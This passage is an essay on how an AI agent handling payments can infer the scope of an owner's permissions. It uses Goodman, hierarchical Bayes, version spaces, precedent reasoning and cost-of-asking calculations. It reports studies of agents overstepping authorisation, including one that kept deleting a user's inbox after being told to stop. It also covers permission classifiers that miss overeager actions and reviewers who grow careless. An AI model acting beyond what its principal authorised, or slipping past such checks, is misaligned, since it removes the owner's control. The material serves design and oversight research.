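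Some overhypotheses have many instances but still should not count. Goodman's example uses an invented word, "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to one particular bagful of marbles. Suppose that in every fleet anyone has examined, the ships are all the same colour. "Every bagleet is uniform in colour" then has many instances and no exceptions, and it implies that the marbles in the bag match. But the fleets are no evidence about the marbles, because navies paint their own ships and did not fill the bag. Goodman's remedy was again entrenchment. Hardly anyone has ever projected "bagleet", so an overhypothesis about bagleets gives almost no support to the claim that the marbles match.

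An agent could make the same mistake with payments. Suppose it also pays the firm's taxes and electricity bills, which the owner always approves. If it grouped the June supplier with the tax office and the electricity company, the owner's past decisions would be uniform for every payee in the group that had a history. One approval would then seem enough to permit all later payments to the new supplier.

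### How much one yes shows

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) turned Goodman's idea into a calculation. Its model is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates quantities at more than one level. At the lower level, it estimates a rate for each category, such as the share of payments to supplier A that the owner would approve. At the upper level, it estimates the average rate across categories and the concentration, which measures how mixed the answers within a category tend to be.

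For yes-or-no answers, the rates of the different categories follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. With a low concentration, most categories have a rate near 0 or near 1, so the answers within each are almost uniform. With a high concentration, every category has a rate close to the average. Write *m* for the average and *c* for the concentration. Then:

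chance of another yes = (*c* × *m* + yeses so far in this category) / (*c* + answers so far in this category)

The concentration works like a number of imaginary earlier answers, of which a share *m* were yes. With an average of 0.5, the formula gives these chances:

| Concentration | No answers yet | After one yes | After three yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (past categories were uniform) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
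| 2 (Laplace's formula) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 (past categories were mixed) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Laplace's formula is the special case in which the concentration is fixed at 2, so it gives the same estimate after one yes whether the owner's past categories were uniform or mixed.

As the "no answers yet" column shows, if the owner has never answered a request about the supplier in the June purchase, the model can only predict the average rate, whatever the concentration. Knowing how uniform her categories are helps the agent judge how much her answer on the €450 payment will show about later payments to the same supplier, but not whether she will approve this one.

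The agent can learn the concentration from the record. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that it considers only the values 0.2 and 10 and thinks them equally likely at the start. If the concentration is 0.2, the chance of three yeses in a row about one supplier is 0.50 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.44. If it is 10, the chance is about 0.16. Three refusals in a row have the same chances, so the uniform record, which contains one run of each, is about 7.6 times as likely with the lower concentration. A similar calculation makes the mixed record about 30 times as likely with the higher one. Weighting the two forecasts by these odds gives the chance of a second yes about a new supplier:

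| What the agent has seen | Chance of a second yes after one yes |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how uniform suppliers are | 0.73 |
| The uniform record | 0.87 |
| The mixed record | 0.56 |

Six answers about two suppliers have changed the forecast a lot, partly because the agent considered only two extreme concentrations. The full model allows every concentration and every average, and its forecast would change less on so little evidence.

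Kemp and colleagues applied the full model to an experiment from 1983. Participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, the Barratos, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most Barratos were brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight. The model received data on twenty imaginary tribes with twenty members each. Skin colour never varied within a tribe, and obesity rates ran from 10% to 40%. After one member of a new tribe, the model estimated that 99% of the tribe had brown skin, but it predicted that most were obese only after many more members. A version that could not learn how uniform the tribes were estimated 75% for both features.

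The spread of cases across categories matters as well as their number. Kemp and colleagues let the model draw 64 marbles in different ways. When it drew 32 from each of two bags, it learned a lot about those bags but little about bags in general. Drawing one from each of 64 bags gave no information about uniformity, since one marble can't show whether the marbles in a bag are alike. The model learned most about uniformity by drawing two from each of 32 bags. Similarly, an owner's answers to one request about each of sixty suppliers would show how often she agrees, but not whether she treats payments to the same supplier alike.

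The owner approved all twelve payments, so every category contains only approvals, however the agent sorts them. The agent can begin to learn which distinctions the owner draws only from a record that contains both approvals and refusals.

### What the designer has to supply

The model does not discover its categories from nothing. Kemp and colleagues fix three things before it receives any data:

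- the features of each case and the values they can take
- the category to which each case belongs
- a starting assumption about how uniform categories are, here a mild expectation that they are fairly uniform

They report that the starting assumption makes little difference to the general pattern of results. The categories matter far more, as experiments with small children suggest. The psychologist Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds four invented nouns, such as "zup", using two objects for each that had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks, the experimenters showed the children a new object with a new name and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three choices. The children picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time (65% in a repeat), where guessing would give 33%. Children of that age do not normally do this, so these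 children had learned from eight objects which feature to look at.

When the experimenters showed the same pairs without names, the children did not extend the preference for shape to new kinds of object. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children, whose failure their model does not predict, may not have realised the two objects in a pair belonged together. An approval record is usually like the lesson without names. It lists payments and answers, but someone else has to decide which payments belong together.

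An agent that searched for the most uniform categories itself would face Goodman's problem again, because it would choose the gerrymandered classes R, which holds only the owner's refusals, and A, which holds only her approvals. Kemp and colleagues have a larger model that finds some groupings without help. It sorts categories into kinds, such as solid objects and substances, and learns a separate average and concentration for each kind. For the firm, it might find that the owner is consistent about each software supplier but judges orders of goods one by one. This could be valuable, but someone would still have to list the suppliers as categories.

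The designer also decides which answers the agent can record. Kemp and colleagues imagine drawing a green marble from a new bag. Someone who has learned that every bag is uniform in color expects more green, while someone who has learned that every bag is either all black or all white has no idea what to expect next. Suppose the owner approves a payment to a new supplier on condition that the firm has thirty days to pay. An agent that can store only "yes" or "no" will record the approval without the condition and never learn that she may want the same terms next time.

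An overhypothesis stated in ordinary terms can still be too broad. "The owner treats all payments to the same supplier alike" might fit all sixty requests, but each of them was for less than €500. Applying it to a €5,000 payment assumes that the owner's decision still depends only on the supplier when the amount is more than ten times any of the earlier ones.

### Predicting one person's answers with other people's

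Real permission decisions show patterns of this sort. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Yuhao Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant that requested personal data for tasks such as booking a flight. For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share" or "never share", or answer yes or no for that occasion and be asked again next time. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart-home tasks, compared with only 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel. One answer about a film database is therefore a good guide to a person's other answers about entertainment, but one answer about a bank is a much weaker guide to their other answers about finance.

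Some of the participants whose answers varied most had distinguished between requests within the same type of task. In finance, they often refused to share social security numbers and account details but agreed to share less sensitive data, such as their savings goals. A model given only the type of task would treat this variation as noise.

The team then built a program to predict the answers. A language model receives the user's past answers, along with some facts about the user, such as age group and attitude to privacy. It also receives recommendations drawn from people who gave similar answers, a technique called collaborative filtering. The program predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. With no past answers from the user it managed 66.9%, and with answers to between one and four past queries it reached 77.7%, a gain of 10.8 percentage points. (One query can involve several pieces of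 data, so even the smallest of these histories may contain several decisions.)

The test contained 7,563 answers, and 5,244 of them were "always share". A program that shared everything would therefore have been right 69.3% of the time, which is better than the model without a history. But accuracy counts a wrong disclosure and a wrong refusal as equally bad. The published error rates imply roughly these numbers:

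| Method | Accuracy | Shared against the user's answer (of 2,319) | Withheld against the user's answer (of 5,244) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 69.3% | 2,319 | 0 |
| Program, no history | 66.9% | about 710 | about 1,800 |
| Program, one to four past queries | 77.7% | about 590 | about 1,100 |
| Program, full history | 85.1% | about 350 | about 780 |

Even without a history, the program would prevent more than two thirds of the unwanted disclosures, but it would also refuse about a third of what users would have allowed. With a full history, it would still disclose 15.2% of the data that users had said it should never share.

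Accuracy rises to 94.4% if the program answers only when it is highly confident, but those cases make up 25.9% of requests. On the other 74.1%, its accuracy works out to about 82%. A system that used only the confident predictions would have to ask the user about roughly three in four requests.

Wu and colleagues also did not test the program on participants' most cautious answers, in which they wanted the assistant to ask again. These made up more than half of the answers, since participants on average chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%. Someone who says "yes, but ask me next time" has already said that a prediction may not replace the next request.

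The program did worst for people whose answers varied most between areas of life. One participant was generally willing to share data for smart-home, travel and health tasks but tended to refuse for social, finance and shopping ones. The program predicted only 49% of this person's answers correctly. Wu and colleagues suspect that it generalized from the many approvals in one group of areas to all areas. A hierarchical model might have done better, since this participant's answers were fairly consistent within each area and varied mainly between areas.

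### What the errors cost and whose answers count

A wrong refusal usually leads to an extra prompt or a failed task, but a wrong disclosure may be impossible to undo, because nobody can ensure that a company deletes a passport number it has received. Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two models that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose language model, removed at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks. RoBERTa-large, an older model trained specially for the job, did so in 21%, but it left less risk from permissions that the agent did not need. Haiku was the better choice only if the system had to handle more than about 84% of tasks without human help. The paper recommends being strict about high-risk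 permissions and generous with low-risk ones, which seems right for payments too. If an agent wrongly refuses a refundable €450 purchase, the owner has an extra message to deal with, but she may lose €5,000 if it wrongly approves a non-refundable order for that amount.

Wu and colleagues' program was already cautious with some sensitive data, refusing 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users had been willing to allow. It was less cautious in social tasks, where it would have shared 23.3% of the data that users had refused to share.

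Adding recommendations based on other people's answers raised the program's accuracy slightly, from 84.4% with only the user's own history to 85.1%. It also cut the share of refusals that the program wrongly overrode from 17.9% to 15.2%. But when a recommendation was wrong, the language model tended to follow it. Among the fifth of users the program predicted worst, about one recommendation in ten was wrong, compared with one in two hundred among the fifth it predicted best. People with unusual preferences are therefore the most likely to have other people's preferences imposed on them.

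People also agree least about sharing the data they most need to protect. Participants were almost evenly split over account credentials and employment details, but nearly all gave the same answer about their music history. Collaborative filtering relies on such agreement, so it works best where a mistake would do little harm.

A more accurate recommendation would still not be a permission, because strangers do not answer on the principal's behalf. If an owner told the agent to follow common practice among firms like hers, the permission would come from her instruction.

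A less troubling way to use other people's answers is to learn which distinctions people tend to draw, and let the individual's own answers settle which side of a distinction is acceptable. If many owners treat all payments to one supplier alike, an agent with a new owner could start with a low concentration for suppliers. Her first yes or no about a supplier would then count heavily. The borrowed assumption could still be wrong for her, but a few pairs of answers about the same suppliers would begin to correct it.

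### Reading too much into an earlier approval

An agent can also give one approval too much weight with no statistics involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that decides whether risky commands may run. The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. Its instructions are the same for every user, apart from a few settings. Under them, the classifier treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of branches (separate lines of work on the same code).

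Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had tried to do more than the user authorised. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed about nine of the 52 overeager ones (17%). With so few overeager cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said or approved as permission for the new act. In one, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code, and the classifier accepted this as consent to a forced update, which can overwrite the code's history. In another, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent, but Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern".

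These over-broad readings use entirely ordinary descriptions. "The user approved something like this" is true of the earlier action, but it leaves out how much damage the new one could do. A single earlier approval would be strong evidence only if the agent already knew that this user treats all such actions alike, and an agent can seldom learn that from one session. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Stricter judgement is possible, but it blocks more ordinary actions. The quick first stage of the two-stage classifier, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones.

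The company published newer results in August 2026, including the comparison in which auto mode caught far more planted commands than human testers did. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval.

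Neither result can replace the 17% figure. Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the code and its surroundings, which does not necessarily make it better at interpreting consent. The flagged sessions came from real work, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks.

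AmPermBench, a harder test from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the limits of what the user authorised. Most of its 128 requests are vague about their scope or target. One asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster that also runs other people's jobs and jobs for other tickets. Only jobs that match the ticket, the owner and the part of the cluster named in the request count as authorised.

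The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%), many of which never reached the classifier because auto mode exempts some routine kinds of action from review. The classifier reviewed 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also reviewed 69 authorised actions and blocked 22.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side in their requests, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work. Comparing high-impact with low-impact systems in their own data is more informative. The classifier stopped 25% of unauthorised actions on high-impact systems and 12% on low-impact ones, but it also stopped 35% of authorised actions on high-impact systems and 9% on low-impact ones. It seems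 to have responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whose job it was or which ticket it belonged to. Ji and colleagues call this breakdown exploratory, because the kinds of task also affected the results.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues built a platform for comparing permission assistants and tested six designs with simulated users. One design turns a single decision into a lasting rule. According to Ting Yan's summary of the result in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Brigham and colleagues also found that user input improved privacy and security, and that no single design was best in every setting. Simulated users draw only the distinctions their programming produces, so the experiment can show that a rule made from one decision sometimes applies too broadly,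 but not how often a real user would object.

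## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

An agent that cannot tell which rule the owner follows can buy the software in June, ask her or drop the idea. The most cautious approach is to buy it only if every rule she might be following allows the purchase.

### Acting where every remaining rule agrees

In the 1970s the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced version spaces, a method by which a program learns a concept from examples. The version space contains every rule on the program's list that fits all the examples so far, and each new example removes the rules that don't fit it. The program can act before only one rule is left. If all the remaining rules permit an act and one of them is correct, the act is safe.

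The result depends on which rules are on the list. If the agent starts with all 65,536 possible rules, 8,192 fit the twelve approvals, and they agree only about the three kinds of payment the owner has already approved. The agent would then have to ask about every other kind. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook section on the method, describes the general case, in which every possible rule is a candidate. One rule that fits the evidence permits everything the learner hasn't seen refused, and another forbids everything it hasn't seen approved, so the learner can conclude nothing about new cases.

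Suppose the agent considers only four ordinary rules instead:

- any payment
- any payment to a listed supplier
- any payment under €500
- any payment under €500 to a listed supplier

All four rules fit the record, and all four permit a €100 non-refundable purchase of goods from a listed supplier. The agent could therefore make that purchase without asking, even though the owner has never seen a payment of that kind. The rules disagree about the June purchase, which "any payment" and "under €500" permit but the two rules that require a listed supplier forbid.

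The agreement about the €100 purchase depends on which rules the designer listed. If the designer had included the narrow rule, which requires that a purchase be software or refundable, the agent would have had to ask about that payment too. Leaving out sensible rules makes an agent more likely to act without asking.

One careless answer can also do a lot of damage, because the method permanently removes a rule after one mismatch. Suppose that in March the owner had approved a €300 payment to an unlisted supplier without reading the request. That approval would remove both rules about listed suppliers, and since the other two permit the June purchase, the agent would buy the software without asking. A careless refusal is easier to notice. If she refused a €300 payment to a listed supplier after a quarrel over a late delivery, none of the four rules would fit her answers, and the agent would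 at least know that its list of rules was incomplete.

### Reasoning from a less favourable case

Lawyers argue *a fortiori* when they say that if a weaker case won, a stronger one should win too. The philosopher John Horty built a formal model of precedent, the result model, on this idea. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) summarises it, a new case should have the same outcome as an earlier one if it has at least the same factors supporting that outcome and no additional factors against it.

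To apply this to the owner, suppose that she prefers listed suppliers to unlisted ones, refundable purchases to non-refundable ones, software to goods, and lower prices to higher ones. Her approval of the €480 payment then covers one of these two purchases:

| Factor | Approved payment | Similar purchase from a listed supplier | June purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €480 | €450 (better) | €450 (better) |
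| Supplier | listed | listed (same) | unlisted (worse) |
| Refund | yes | yes (same) | yes (same) |
| Type | software | software (same) | software (same) |
| Covered? | | yes | no |

The June purchase is €30 cheaper, but the model has no way to trade one factor off against another, so a lower price cannot make up for a worse supplier.

This is equivalent to acting where all the remaining rules agree, if the agent's list contains every rule that respects the owner's preferences. A rule respects them if improving an act on one factor never turns a yes into a no. With the four yes-or-no features used earlier, only 168 of the 65,536 possible rules do so, and 134 of these fit the record. Those 134 still disagree about every kind of act the owner hasn't approved, but they no longer divide evenly. Among them, 123 permit the June purchase, and only one permits the €5,000 non-refundable purchase of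 goods from an unknown supplier. When all 8,192 rules were candidates, half permitted each of these purchases. Knowing whether each factor counts for or against an act is therefore enough to separate the modest purchase from the reckless one. The counts don't give a probability of approval, since nothing justifies giving the 134 rules equal weight.

The directions also exclude the June-switch rule. After 1 June, that rule permits payments to unlisted suppliers and forbids the same payments to listed ones, so switching to a better supplier would make a permitted payment forbidden. But the directions could allow a rule that ends all permission on 1 June if the designer listed "before 1 June" as a factor in favour.

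Past approvals and refusals settle only parts of a price scale. If the owner approved refundable software from a listed supplier at €480 and refused it at €900, prices up to €480 are covered, prices from €900 upwards are excluded, and those in between are open. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes the same pattern with more than one scale. Past decisions settle the areas on either side, and lawyers can draw many different lines, straight or curved, through the area between.

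That paper also warns that factors may not be independent, which can undermine a fortiori reasoning even where it seems safest. A low price normally counts in favour of a payment, but if an unknown supplier offers a €400 program for €40, the price is a reason to suspect fraud. Likewise, a refund promise is worth less from a company that nobody at the firm has dealt with.

Someone therefore has to choose the factors and their directions. In court, the two sides argue about which factors apply and the judge decides. An agent's designer usually makes this choice alone, as ConLeash's designers did when they fixed its four labels and the order of the values on each. The owner is better placed to choose because the directions describe what she wants, and she could check a short list in a few minutes.

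Her answers may show that the agent has missed a factor. Suppose she approved the €480 payment but later refused a similar one for €300. A €400 payment of the same kind is smaller than one she approved and larger than one she refused, so the record implies both that she would approve it and that she would refuse it. The agent should ask her, and it may learn about the quarrel over the late delivery.

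The agent would learn more if it also recorded the owner's reasons. Horty's other model, the reason model, treats a decision as a ranking of reasons. Suppose the owner approved a non-refundable software purchase and explained, "That's fine, they're on our list." She has then ranked the supplier's place on the list above the lack of a refund. On this model, her approval also covers non-refundable goods from a listed supplier at the same price, as long as there is no new reason against the purchase. On the result model, her approval would not cover them, because they are not software, and being software was a factor in favour of the original purchase.

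### Weighing a mistake against a question

Neither method settles the June purchase, but the agent can still compare what a mistake and a question would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the owner would approve, *L* the loss if the agent makes a payment she would have refused, and *c* the cost of asking, including her time and any delay. If she always answers correctly, acting without asking is cheaper only if:

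(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c* / *L*

Suppose a question costs €2 and a mistake would lose the whole €450. The agent should then act without asking only if *p* exceeds 1 − 2/450, or about 99.6%. By Laplace's formula, it would need 224 approvals in a row to be that confident. Even in the longer record of sixty requests, no reference class has nearly that many, so the agent should ask, whichever class it uses.

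The June purchase is refundable, however. If returning the software would cost the firm only €10 in fees and staff time, *p* needs to exceed only 80%, and whether the agent should buy or ask depends on the reference class. In the record of sixty requests, the owner approved 29 of the 30 for software and three of the six that involved unlisted suppliers. Laplace's formula gives 94% for software, which favours buying, and 50% for unlisted suppliers, which favours asking. If the agent thinks the two rates are equally likely to be right, its estimate is their average, 72%, and it should ask.

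Holding back also has a cost, because the firm loses the benefit of a purchase the owner would have approved. If the software is worth €30 more to the firm than its price, holding back costs *p* × €30 on average, which is less than the €2 cost of asking when *p* is below about 7%. With a €10 loss at stake, the agent should therefore hold back below about 7%, ask between 7% and 80%, and consider acting alone only above 80%.

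Even then, a low expected cost does not give the agent permission to act. The owner may object to not being asked, even about a payment she would have approved. If *w* is the cost of that objection, the expected cost of acting alone is (1 − *p*) × *L* + *w*, and once *w* is greater than *c*, no probability of approval is high enough to justify acting without asking. The agent can use the 80% threshold only if the owner has agreed to let it act on its own estimates for purchases like this one.

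People who use coding agents seem to weigh similar things. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% of those who answered the permissions questions were more likely to grant access with clear limits, and 82.2% were more likely to grant it in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less harm. One interviewee relied on backups so that an agent's deletions could be undone. An agent can often reduce *L* in the same way, by copying a file before deleting it or choosing a supplier that offers refunds. Even with such precautions, 61.7% of the same respondents would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant full administrative control of their computer. An agent that knows of such a limit should hold back without asking.

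The thresholds depend heavily on the penalty assigned to each kind of mistake. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) set the penalty at 50 for letting a forbidden action through and 1 for an unnecessary interruption. An agent using those figures should act alone only if the chance that the action is forbidden is below 2%. On 125 deliberately difficult coding actions, the policy with the lowest penalty for Turan's automated guard was to ask about almost everything, although a less extreme ratio would have allowed it to do more alone. Three reviewers simulated by language models also disagreed about the risks. The cautious one called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. An agent therefore needs to know what its own principal considers a serious loss.

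### Choosing and wording the question

Before asking for a wider permission, the agent should check whether it needs one. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the permissions a task requires depend on the plan the agent chooses. They propose that it look first for a plan π that is good enough for the task and satisfies:

A(π) ⊆ G

A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set the agent already has. If a listed supplier sells an equally good program for €470, the agent can buy it under its existing approvals and has no reason to ask about the unlisted supplier.

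If no such plan exists, the agent should choose a question that divides the remaining rules as evenly as possible. For the four ordinary rules, the possible questions compare as follows:

| Payment the agent asks about | Rules left after a yes | Rules left after a no | Average left, if all four are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| €450, unlisted supplier (the June purchase) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| €5,000, listed supplier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
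| €5,000, unlisted supplier | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| €100, listed supplier | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Asking about the first two payments would always identify one of the four rules, but the agent needs only the first answer now. The second question would take up the owner's time over a payment that may never come up, so it can wait until the firm wants to spend €5,000.

When the agent asks for permission, it should name the category on which the rules disagree. If it asks only "May I pay €450 to this company?" and the owner agrees, her approval removes both rules about listed suppliers from the version space, even if she didn't notice that the supplier was new. The agent could instead ask, "This supplier is not on your list. May I buy refundable software under €500 from unlisted suppliers, or only this program?"

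Existing systems often ask much worse questions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In 31 of the user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, prompts did not explain what a command would do to the user's files. One prompt asked to run a routine-looking setup script, and approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. Zhou and Zhang recommend that a request explain what extra access it would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

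A refusal needs the same care. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but continued the task another way, and the programmer could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. If the owner says no to the June purchase, she may be refusing this supplier, all unlisted suppliers or the program itself. An agent that doesn't find out which she meant might buy the same program through a listed reseller, which would help her in the first two cases but defy her in the third.

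### Recording limits and expiry

Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for as long as its conditions still hold. A program can do this only if it has recorded the conditions. Suppose the owner agrees to the wider permission in June and adds some limits. The agent's record might then read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | €450, refundable software, unlisted supplier; suggested by the agent |
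| Answer | yes |
| Category approved | refundable software under €500 from unlisted suppliers |
| Reason | the firm can get its money back |
| Total limit | €1,000 |
| Ends | 30 September, or earlier if she withdraws it |
| Ask again if | a supplier changes its refund terms |

The total limit is there because a limit on single payments doesn't restrict their number. Twenty payments of €450 would each be under €500 but add up to €9,000.

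A total is harder to enforce if several agents share the work. After the first purchase, €550 of the €1,000 remains. If two agents check the balance at the same moment and each spends €450, the total reaches €1,350, even though each agent saw enough money for its own purchase. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent check the balance and reserve the amount in a single step, so that no other agent can use the same money. They also discuss requests whose outcome is unknown. If the bank's system stops responding during a payment, the agent should count the €450 as spent until it finds out what happened. If it tries again immediately, it could pay the supplier twice.

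An approval can also become out of date before it expires. Zhou and Zhang describe a software tool that begins sending data to an outside company while keeping the same name and inputs. A program that compares only names would keep applying the old approval to behaviour the user never considered. The entry about refund terms guards against a similar change. If a supplier stops giving refunds, the owner's reason no longer applies, and the agent should ask her again.

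An expiry date changes the agent's permission overnight, like the switch in a gerrymandered rule, but it isn't arbitrary, because the owner chose it. When the date passes, the agent goes back to asking instead of adopting the opposite rule. Her old answer is still evidence of what she might say next time, but it no longer gives permission.

Software outside the agent should enforce these limits, because an agent might not follow the instructions it is given. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

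### When more questions bring worse answers

One objection to asking is that each question may make the next answer less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Generally lower standards or smaller changes would not explain the rise, because approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, and the typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same. But the reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that reviewers' behaviour changed, but found no decline in the language of their reviews.

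Turan simulated how a reviewer's fatigue could affect safety. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones went through. The best policy asked about 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it, so the simulation shows only that asking less would be safer if people tire in roughly this way.

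Asking less often does not guarantee better answers, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided on every action, but when asked about something beyond the task, they approved it more often (67% of the time, against 40%). The sessions were probably too short to cause much fatigue, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. People in every group reported feeling about equally in control, so an agent cannot rely on its principal to notice when her answers are getting worse.

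The cost calculation has to change if the owner sometimes approves payments that she would refuse on reflection. Let *a* be the chance that she approves such a payment. Asking then costs:

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *L*

In Anthropic's experiment, *a* was 86.4% for the average tester. The table compares the options when *p* is 50%, a question costs €2 and an acceptable purchase is worth €30 more than its price:

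| Loss from a mistake | Act without asking | Ask a careful owner (*a* = 0) | Ask an owner like the average tester | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €450 | €225 | €2 | €196 | €15 |
| €10 | €5 | €2 | €6 | €15 |

If the whole €450 is at stake and the owner isn't reading the requests, the agent should hold back, because asking her gives almost no protection. For the refundable purchase, acting without asking now looks slightly cheaper than asking. But an agent that reasoned this way would act more freely the less attentive its principal was. Even a careless yes gives permission, which the agent's own estimate does not, so it is better to ask fewer questions that each cover more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes systems that ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The owner could approve €1,500 of software for two new employees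 in one decision instead of five.

An agent can also watch for signs that the answers are becoming careless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several:

- the principal spends less time on each request but approves as many as before
- she takes no longer over complicated requests than over simple ones
- she stops asking for more information when more is at stake

The paper also suggests planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. With the owner's agreement, her accountant could occasionally slip in a request that she ought to refuse, and the program would cancel the payment if she approved it. The agent could then estimate *a*, which it cannot do from her ordinary approvals. But every planted request uses some of her attention, and someone who answers only a few real requests a month probably doesn't need many tests.
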